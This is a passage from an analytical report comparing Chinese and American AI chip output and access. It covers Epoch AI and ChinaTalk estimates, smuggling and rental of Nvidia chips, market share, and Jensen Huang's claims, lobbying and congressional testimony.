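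He also allowed less for Huawei than he thought. Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 chips for 2025, some of them slower 910Bs, and the high case for that year has only about a tenth more computing power than those chips.

The conclusion holds after both corrections. McGuire's cases for 2026 come to about 660,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 falls between them. McGuire's cases equal 2.9% and 5.7% of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. The fall to 2% in 2027 is less certain, because it requires Nvidia to make well over 100 million H100-equivalents that year, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make slightly less than 100 million even in 2028.

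In McGuire's high case, Huawei's chips from 2025 to 2027 would fill fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix machines and about 600 of the 8,192-chip SuperPoDs. Nvidia's chips from those years would fill almost 300,000 72-chip racks.

### Testing Epoch AI's ratio

Epoch AI also varied the source of Huawei's memory, the measure of output and the year.

| Assumption | Year | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
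|---|---|---|
| All sources of memory | 2026 | 3.8% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | about 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1% |
| Chinese HBM only, measured by memory bandwidth | 2026 | 1.4% |
| Chinese HBM only, measured by memory bandwidth | 2028 | 3.2% |
| Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | 2028 | 11% |
| Very rapid growth in Chinese memory | 2030 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

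The cases with only Chinese HBM leave out the 950PR, which uses slower memory, as well as the foreign stockpile and smuggled memory. Epoch AI splits the remaining gap into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

Huawei's memory supply improves greatly in these two years, but Nvidia's newer chips do much more arithmetic per gigabyte, which cancels more than half of the benefit.

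The two bandwidth figures are higher than the arithmetic ones for the same chips because Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte of memory is smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic. In 2026 Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. In 2028 Nvidia's have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte and 9 times as much arithmetic. The bandwidth figures are not directly comparable with the 3.8%, which covers all of Huawei's chips. The bandwidth of all 1.5 million Ascends, including the 950PRs, is a little under 6% of Nvidia's total for 2026. Bandwidth is the better measure for a company that mostly runs finished models, and Huawei's total as a share of Nvidia's is about 1.5 times as high in bandwidth as in arithmetic.

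Epoch AI calls the smuggling case "implausibly large". At $15 per gigabyte, it would require more than $40 billion worth of memory, while Epoch AI thinks smugglers supplied less than $200 million worth for Huawei's 2026 chips. Huawei would also need enough logic dies for around 11 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI assumes SMIC could make.

The 2030 case assumes that Chinese memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some published estimates, and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares this with Nvidia's 2028 output, so its percentage overstates Huawei's position in 2030. If Nvidia's output grew by 50% a year after 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 5–8% of Nvidia's.

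That calculation also uses guesses about the Ascend 980, since Epoch AI had no specifications for it. Huawei's September 2026 roadmap now lists the chip with slightly less 8-bit speed than Epoch AI assumed, but 75% more 4-bit speed. If each chip needs as much memory as Epoch AI assumed, Huawei's 2030 output would be a tenth lower at 8 bits and three-quarters higher at 4 bits. This is the only case where the choice of precision could make a real difference to the total, though Huawei would still be well behind.

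### All Chinese designers against all American ones

China and the United States have other chip designers besides Huawei and Nvidia, and McGuire expected a national comparison to favour the United States more. He calculated that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add 12% to Huawei's computing power in the high case for 2025, while Google's AI chips (TPUs) would add 34% to Nvidia's. Including both would lower the 5% share to 4.2%.

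Counting only Cambricon understates the Chinese total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts nine Chinese designers besides Huawei. Their chips to date equal the computing power of about 204,000 H100s, which adds 29% to Huawei's 701,000. Alibaba's T-Head contributes the most, with 470,000 chips that equal only 70,500 H100s.

The American side has grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The third-quarter shipments alone had more than twice the computing power that Huawei was expected to produce in the whole year.

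If the other Chinese designers again add 29%, China's total for 2026 is about 1.14 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips and six months of TPUs come to 26 million. China's total is 4.4% of that, and including the remaining TPUs and the chips from AMD and Amazon would lower the figure to about 4% or less. Even if the other Chinese designers matched Huawei's computing power, as they roughly matched its number of cards in 2025, the figure would be under 7%. Comparing countries instead of companies therefore has little effect on the production gap.

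### The computing power China can use

Chinese developers have had access to much more computing power than Chinese companies have made. ChinaTalk added up four sources, counting chips to roughly the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
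| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only about a third of the total came from Chinese designers, and many of those chips contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung.

ChinaTalk compares its total with an Epoch AI estimate that the leading American designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. By these figures, American companies had designed about 22 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, but the rest of the world had only about six times as much available to use as China did. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data and reports a similar ratio, about seven to one, between the United States and China. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

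In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI models would need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished. The match is still weaker support than it looks, because an estimate of demand depends on how busy the chips are. If they do useful work half as much of the time as assumed, China needs twice as many. Corvino calls his method less precise and acknowledges that the two estimates may be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

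A national total is also a poor measure of how much computing power one developer can use at once. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Legal imports and the three million H200s

Legal imports are the best-documented source because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk takes most of its numbers from Epoch AI's sales data:

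| Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

China bought nearly 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provided less than twice as much total arithmetic throughput. However, the H20 has ample memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful these imports were to Chinese companies.

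Nvidia's H200 could have greatly increased the computing power available to China. McGuire examined what would happen if Nvidia sent China three million of them in 2026. The shipment would equal 3 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China could use. In McGuire's high case, China's own production would reach only about 2 million H100-equivalents in 2027, so he wrote that China would need until 2028 or 2029 to make 3 million in a year. He added that if four large Chinese companies split the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then in operation.

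The figure of three million H200s was a scenario, and the actual rules made it hard to reach. King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that US licences reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000 H200s, so Nvidia would have needed 40 customers to buy the maximum.

Actual sales were far smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation chips to China in its third quarter. At $25,000 each, the price of H100s in two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, that would be about 96,000 chips, or about 3% of McGuire's three million. Their combined computing power would be around a ninth of Huawei's computing output for the year.

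Nvidia has again left China out of its revenue forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The forecast alone would be poor evidence that sales are over, and the halt in shipments is better evidence. In August, after the first H200s had shipped, Nvidia also forecast no data-centre revenue from China (*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Stan, 2026), and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there.

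### Smuggled chips

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

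The first estimate starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations describe as missing or diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the number to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of smuggled chips. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

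The second method starts with dealers inside China:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers

Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Those ranges allow a total for the year of anywhere from under 8,000 to 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI draws thousands of random combinations to find which totals are most likely, and gets a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

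Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. They allege that most of these went to China through brokers, but the only amount they explicitly place there is the $510 million worth they say was diverted in April and May 2025. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says the company's owners may have ties to China. None of this proves that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

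A single case can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro news. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is within Epoch AI's range, but this is not independent confirmation because both build on CNAS's work.

Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may be the ones in the court cases. Still, a gap that large on one route makes a total of only a few tens of thousands hard to believe.

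### Rented chips

Rental is probably the largest of the four sources and the least certain. It was mostly legal until the rule of November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal in which Tencent gained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the two deals total nearly 130,000 H100-equivalents.

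ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known overseas project and added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, which gave a median of 1.03 million. King instead estimated lower and upper bounds. Her lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million that American designers had sold, then subtracted chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, sales to China, and the capacity that leading American AI developers use. That left about 9 million that a Chinese customer could in principle have rented. King thinks the real number is probably near the lower bound.

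One building site in Johor, Malaysia, shows why the range is so wide. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus holds 584,000 H100-equivalents and lists the chips' owner as unknown. If Chinese companies rented the whole campus, it would account for more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Distance matters much less for training when all the chips are in the same data centre, so the rented chips are probably useful for training as well as for serving models.

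The new American rule could remove much of this supply. It requires a licence above a set level of total processing performance (TPP), and Tencent's 15,000 B200s have at least 45 times that level. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million.

### Market share

Huawei's position looks very different when measured by market share. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. It forecast that Huawei's share would rise to about 50% in 2026 while Nvidia's fell to around 8% (Associated Press, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, ABC News, 2026).

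Estimates of Huawei's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 depend on what the analyst counts. According to IDC, Chinese vendors together sold 41% of the cards in China, and Huawei made about half of those, so its share by number of cards was about 20%. Bernstein's figure is twice as high. This may be because analysts often measure market share by revenue, and Huawei's Ascend chips cost more than most other Chinese chips.

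Huawei's share can also rise without an increase in its production. If Huawei and Nvidia each sell $8 billion of chips in China and other companies sell $4 billion, Huawei has 40% of the market. If Nvidia's sales then fall to $1 billion and nothing else changes, Huawei's share rises to 62%. Something like this happened after H20 sales stopped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, and attributes the change to the pause in Nvidia's exports. Higher prices can also raise Huawei's share of revenue. Huawei raised its prices in 2026 because memory was scarce, so it could earn more from the same number of chips.

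Huawei can have half of China's market while producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia because that market is now small compared with Nvidia's worldwide production. If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents were half of what China bought in 2026, the whole market would be 1.76 million, or less than 8% of what Nvidia makes. Nvidia's 8% share of that market would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of its output.

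A large share of sales doesn't show that Huawei can meet demand either. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that Chinese companies still wanted more AI chips than they could get. In such a shortage, Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, and its market share depends largely on how many foreign chips the US and Chinese governments allow into China.

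## Nvidia and other foreign sellers

Nvidia used to sell nearly all of China's AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the export controls and gave the smallest published estimate of China's lag. Nvidia would gain if Washington believed that estimate and loosened the controls, which is a reason to check Huang's claims. Some of the evidence to check them against comes from Nvidia.

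### What China is worth to Nvidia

Huang usually values the Chinese market at $50 billion. In May 2025 he told CNBC that it would probably reach that size in "the next couple or three years" (Lim, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang warns of a ‘tremendous loss’*, 2025). On an earnings call three weeks later, he described the $50 billion market as already existing and "effectively closed to US industry" (AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

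The $50 billion covers purchases from every seller. In the same month, Huang said Nvidia's share of the market was 50%, down from 95% when President Biden took office (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). At that share, Nvidia might have hoped for $25 billion a year.

That $25 billion matters less to Nvidia now than it did in 2025. Nvidia reported revenue of $46.7 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2025 and $96.2 billion for the same quarter in 2026. At those rates, $25 billion would have been 13% of a year's revenue in 2025 and 6.5% in 2026. Before the controls of October 2022, China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue.

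Nvidia's losses from the controls also look small beside its present revenue. It expected a $5.5 billion charge when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and later booked $4.5 billion, about four days of its current revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, H200s for China brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year because Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered. In the following quarter it sold $2.4 billion of chips to China, about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue it had forecast.

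Nvidia can clearly prosper without China for now, but its larger interest is long-term. If Huawei grew big enough to sell AI chips around the world, it would compete for the rest of Nvidia's revenue, and developers would depend less on Nvidia's software. Huang says this outcome would also harm the United States, so it is hard to tell from his argument alone whether he is thinking of the country's interest or his company's.

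Nvidia's spending on lobbying rose quickly as the stakes grew. It spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with $640,000 in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Nvidia (2026) disclosed another $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026. Its report names three bills on chip exports:

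- the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are
- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China
- the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to rented chips

The disclosure form doesn't ask which side a company took.

These are tiny sums for Nvidia, and it is not the biggest spender in this dispute. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $1.25 million for Nvidia in the second quarter, which the company earns in under two minutes. Anthropic, an AI developer that wants tighter controls, spent $1.97 million. In the third quarter those two companies and OpenAI together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the reporting arm of a government watchdog. (That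 increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas Issue One's figures for the three add up to $4.4 million, so the two groups must count differently.)

Huang's personal access probably matters more than Nvidia's lobbying budget. *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports that he met President Trump to discuss export controls days before the H200 announcement. Around the same time, Congress dropped provisions from the annual defence bill that would have limited AI chip sales to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Neither event shows that Huang's lobbying was decisive, since White House officials also had their own assessment of Huawei.

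### Huang's claims in date order

| Date | Occasion | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | CNBC interview, weeks after the H20 restriction | Losing a $50 billion market would be "a tremendous loss" | Lim |
| 21 May 2025 | Computex trade show, Taipei | "The export control was a failure"; Nvidia's share in China fell from 95% to 50% | Dyos |
| 28 May 2025 | Earnings call | Shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthens them abroad | AsiaOne |
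| September 2025 | BG2 podcast, after Beijing raised concerns about the H20 | China is "nanoseconds behind us" | Windows Central |
| October 2025 | Public remarks, with Nvidia shut out of China | Nvidia's share in China went from 95% to 0% | Nusca |
| November 2025 | Statement that Nvidia posted, a month before the H200 approval | China is "nanoseconds behind America in AI" | Combs |
| October 2026 | Interview with Fortune | The opportunity in China is "large and growing" | Nusca |
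| 1 December 2026 | Prepared remarks to two House committees | Restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market | EconoTimes |

Only the two "nanoseconds" remarks estimate the gap. Huang made both in the three months before the H200 decision, when Nvidia was selling almost nothing in China and lobbying for permission to sell more. The timing fits Nvidia's interest, but he did not adopt the view just for that campaign, since Lim wrote in May 2025 that Huang had warned that China was not far behind in AI. The remarks are weak evidence because he gave no measure that anyone could check. On published measures such as arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and yearly output, Huawei's chips are not close enough to justify "nanoseconds".

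Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025 as a whole, so Huang's "0%" is wrong for the year. It is nearly right for the autumn, since Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s in the quarter it reported that November, according to TrendForce. Huang's figures show how much business Nvidia lost when governments stopped its sales, but they are weak evidence of how good Huawei's chips are.

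By December 2026 Huang's emphasis had shifted from how close China was to what it might become. He had earlier put China nanoseconds behind, but his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), contains no estimate of the gap and doesn't mention Huawei. In it he calls Nvidia "the world leader in advanced computing technologies" and promises to help keep America in the lead.

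### What Nvidia tells investors and customers

When Nvidia launches a product, it stresses how far ahead its newest chips are. At the company's developer conference in March 2025, Huang joked that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, you couldn't give the older Hopper chips away. The H100 and H200, both Hopper chips, have the same arithmetic speed, about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950, so by that standard Huawei's chip would seem to be worth even less.

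That joke is no more reliable than the podcast remark, because Nvidia wanted its customers to upgrade. Chinese companies still wanted Hopper chips long after Blackwell went on sale, and Nvidia took in billions of dollars from the ones it could legally sell them. Nvidia benefits if the gap looks small when it argues about export controls and large when it sells new chips, and its statements about the gap vary accordingly.

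Statements to investors deserve more weight, since a company that misleads its shareholders risks being sued. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that large orders for the H20 had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to TrendForce. Nvidia has also listed Huawei among its competitors in its annual reports since early 2024. So Nvidia tells investors as well as politicians that Huawei is a threat.

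But Kress was talking about the H20, and Huawei's 910C is more than five times as fast as that chip in arithmetic. Huawei could therefore compete well with the chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell in China and still be far behind the B300. Nvidia's warnings about Huawei and its boasts about its own products seem to conflict largely because they refer to different Nvidia chips.

Nvidia has left China out of its revenue forecasts since August 2025, yet Huang still called the Chinese opportunity "large and growing" in October 2026. The forecasts leave out sales that the US or Chinese government might block, so they don't imply that Chinese customers have stopped wanting Nvidia's chips.

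Huang's statements conflict on whether China can do without those chips. At Computex, he suggested that it could: "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own." But he told Fortune that Nvidia could be "of great service" to China by providing computing resources, which he called really important to its economy. If Nvidia's chips matter that much and Huawei can't readily replace them, withholding them hurts China, as supporters of the controls have always said.

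Huang's Senate statement also implies that the number of good chips a country has affects how well it does in AI. One of its principles is that American buyers should get the best chips first, and that America should have more of them than any other country. McGuire and Moolenaar defend the controls from the same premise. Huang disagrees with them about how large America's lead in chip numbers needs to be, and about what happens to Huawei in the meantime.

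### The argument that controls strengthen Huawei

Huang's best argument is stronger if China is far behind, because a country that has nearly caught up has little reason to depend on Nvidia.

The first step in the argument is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can charge them more because they have few alternatives. If Huawei sells 1.5 million chips a year, every $1,000 added to the price brings in another $1.5 billion. It can spend that on chip design, its own factories or helping its memory suppliers expand.

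The effect lasts because switching software takes work. A developer who moves a model from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's counterpart, has to rewrite code and fix faults, but most of that work is done only once. Staying with Huawei then takes little effort, so some of these customers might not come back even if Washington lifted the controls five years later.

Finally, once Huawei made more chips than China needed, it could export them together with Chinese AI models that already ran well on them. The United States would then have lost both the sales and its leverage. Huang told the House committees that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile-network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. AsiaOne reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's: China gets hooked, "and then once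 they're hooked up, we have power over them".

Each step is plausible, and the work DeepSeek and others did on Ascend software in 2026 is some evidence for the step about developers.

Critics reply that China would build up Huawei anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." He expects China to develop its own industry "one way or another" and thinks chip sales would only boost China during the many years this takes. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has an interest here too.

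Beijing's conduct since the H200 decision supports Amodei on this point. Washington partly opened the market, but Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Beijing has also tried to bar China's large technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, according to Nusca. Huawei's home market would therefore be largely protected whatever Washington did. A defender of Nvidia could argue that the 2022 controls made Beijing determined to replace American chips. That may be partly true, but it doesn't show that selling chips now would undo the effect.

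The critics also reply that Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) prevents it from making much more. Extra demand from customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips therefore raises Huawei's prices in the short run and leaves its output about the same.

This reply is strong for 2026 and 2027 but weaker for later years, because Huang argues that higher prices give Huawei the money to expand. How much that money helps depends on what limits Chinese memory production. Huawei's profits could do a lot to speed up CXMT, China's main memory maker, if it lacks capital, but will do little if it mostly lacks experience and machines. Lack of capital is the less likely problem because Beijing supports the industry.

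The comparison with 5G is also flawed. Huawei could have its chips made by TSMC while it was building its position in mobile networks, but it lost that right in 2020, and its AI chips are harder to make than most of what goes into a mobile network. To repeat its success abroad, Huawei would first have to satisfy demand at home, because at its 2026 output every chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

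### What would settle it

Huang's argument depends on Nvidia's chips displacing Huawei's. The clearest evidence would come from a period in which Chinese companies could buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. If Huawei then had unsold stock or cut its prices, Nvidia's chips would be displacing Huawei's. If Huawei still sold everything at the same price, Nvidia's chips would mainly be adding to China's computing power.

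The second half of 2026 was a small test of this kind. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips to China in a single quarter, yet Huawei raised the indicated price of its 950DT card over two months that fell mostly in that quarter. This is weak evidence for the critics, because Nvidia's shipments were small compared with Huawei's output, and rising memory costs would have pushed up Huawei's prices anyway. Huawei's order book would be better evidence than its prices, but Huawei doesn't publish it.

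To judge the long-run effects, it would help to know how much of Huawei's investment comes from AI chip profits, and how much from the state and from its phone and network businesses. If AI chip profits fund only a small part, losing AI chip customers would hardly slow Huawei down. It would also help to know which chips developers buy when they can choose freely. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia. If companies that had already moved to CANN kept buying Ascends when Nvidia chips were available at a fair price, Huang would have been right about software.

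On present evidence, the critics have the better case for the next two years or so. After that, which side has the better case depends on how fast Chinese memory production grows, and neither has shown that its preferred policy would change that rate.

### Shipment data and the testimony on Megaspeed

Researchers have to use court cases, customs records and interviews with dealers to infer how many Nvidia chips reached China. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to each customer, though not necessarily where they went next. Its records would still remove much of the guesswork.

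Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is the most important example. By comparing Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed with the number of chips now in Megaspeed's data centres, investigators could probably narrow Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for chip smuggling more than any new statistical model could.

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Two House committees asked him about this on 1 December 2026, in a closed interview that lasted most of the day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he replied that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but he would not say whether he stood by the earlier remark. The committee says he could not recall or did not know:

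- how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much revenue they brought in
- whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries
- what checks Nvidia had made on the company
- why Nvidia stopped selling to it

Huang told the committees that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and for checks on customers.

This account comes from the committee's Republican majority, which chose what to publish. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills on which Nvidia lobbied. But CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) also reports that Huang mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" during nearly 12 hours of testimony.

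Two days later Huang went further, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In the written statement he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so.

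Those denials concern what Nvidia believed and leave open whether Megaspeed diverted chips, which Huang said the company was still investigating. EconoTimes noted on 2 December that nobody had established any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors to justify chip sales, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. To have lied, Huang must have known his statements were false, and the published testimony doesn't settle what he knew in 2025. It does show that his assurance that year was weak evidence, because he said in the House interview that he could not say what checks Nvidia had made on one of the customers most in question.

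Nvidia's denials of smuggling also affect estimates of the gap, but in the opposite direction from the "nanoseconds" claim. If no chips were smuggled, ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power available to China would fall by about a sixth, and China would look further behind. Nvidia benefits from high estimates of Huawei's capabilities, which make the controls look futile, and from low estimates of smuggling, which spare it stricter checks on its customers. An analyst who assumed that Nvidia always exaggerates China's strength would therefore adjust its smuggling claims in the wrong direction.

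Nvidia has since promised to watch its chips more closely. It says its new Fleet Intelligence software helps to detect smuggling. On 30 November it announced that a wider programme with cloud companies outside the United States would cover more than 100,000 chips in use, which is less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Totals by country from such a system would be very useful to researchers, but Nvidia hasn't said it will publish any.

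The hearings followed three turbulent weeks at Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but he says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Nvidia first ruled out his return, then reinstated him at Trump's behest eleven days after announcing his resignation. While he was gone, the company stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had licences to sell them.

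The Straits Times column *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) argued that the scandal had swept away Huang's case for selling to China, "whether he was wrong or right". The scandal may have ended his influence in Washington, but his case rests on Huawei's profits, software and memory supply, which the scandal did not change.

### AMD and the makers of chipmaking machines

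AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has a similar interest but much less at stake, because it has sold far fewer AI chips to China. In May 2025 it expected the new licence rule to reduce its revenue by $1.5 billion, according to Lim. (Nvidia's $5.5 billion was a charge for stock and orders, so the two sums aren't comparable.) That month Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, made a milder version of Huang's argument to a Senate committee, saying that other technologies would fill the space if American ones could not spread. She did not estimate how far behind China is.

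Four foreign companies that make chipmaking machines relied on China more than Nvidia had before the controls. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines and the leading maker of the older DUV ones. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. In their 2024 annual results, China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue, 37% of Applied Materials', 42% of Lam's and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's, although Chinese factories were probably stocking up at the time in case the rules tightened.

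Nvidia loses customers when China makes its own AI chips, but companies that make chipmaking equipment gain them, because each new Chinese factory needs equipment. These companies have no reason to want Huawei to fail, as long as they are allowed to sell to its suppliers.

ASML's leaders have made two different but compatible claims about China, and both suit the company. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them, though this would take time. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Wennink's claim is an argument against new controls. Fouquet's suggests that the EUV ban already does enough, so governments can safely let ASML keep selling DUV machines.

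Fouquet's figure is well above CEIAS's estimate that China's logic manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC, but Epoch AI's forecast is consistent with the low end of his range. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of that process before 2030. SMIC would then be about ten years behind in 2030 by this measure.

Nvidia and ASML both want to sell to China, but Nvidia's estimate of the gap is "nanoseconds" and ASML's is 15 years. Each estimate suits the company that gave it, because Nvidia wants to end a restriction and ASML wants to avoid another. Their shared interest in Chinese customers is therefore not enough to predict either number. Nvidia's estimate also refers to AI, while ASML's refers to making chips without EUV.

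Sales of chipmaking equipment also affect Huang's argument about Huawei, because higher profits can increase China's output of chips only if its factories can buy or build more equipment. CXMT, whose supply of memory limits Huawei's production, was still allowed to buy American equipment as of September 2025. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China this equipment as well as powerful chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on the equipment were crucial to America's lead. If those controls became much tighter, Huawei could still earn more in a market without Nvidia, but the money would buy it less capacity.

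## What Chinese companies and officials say about the gap

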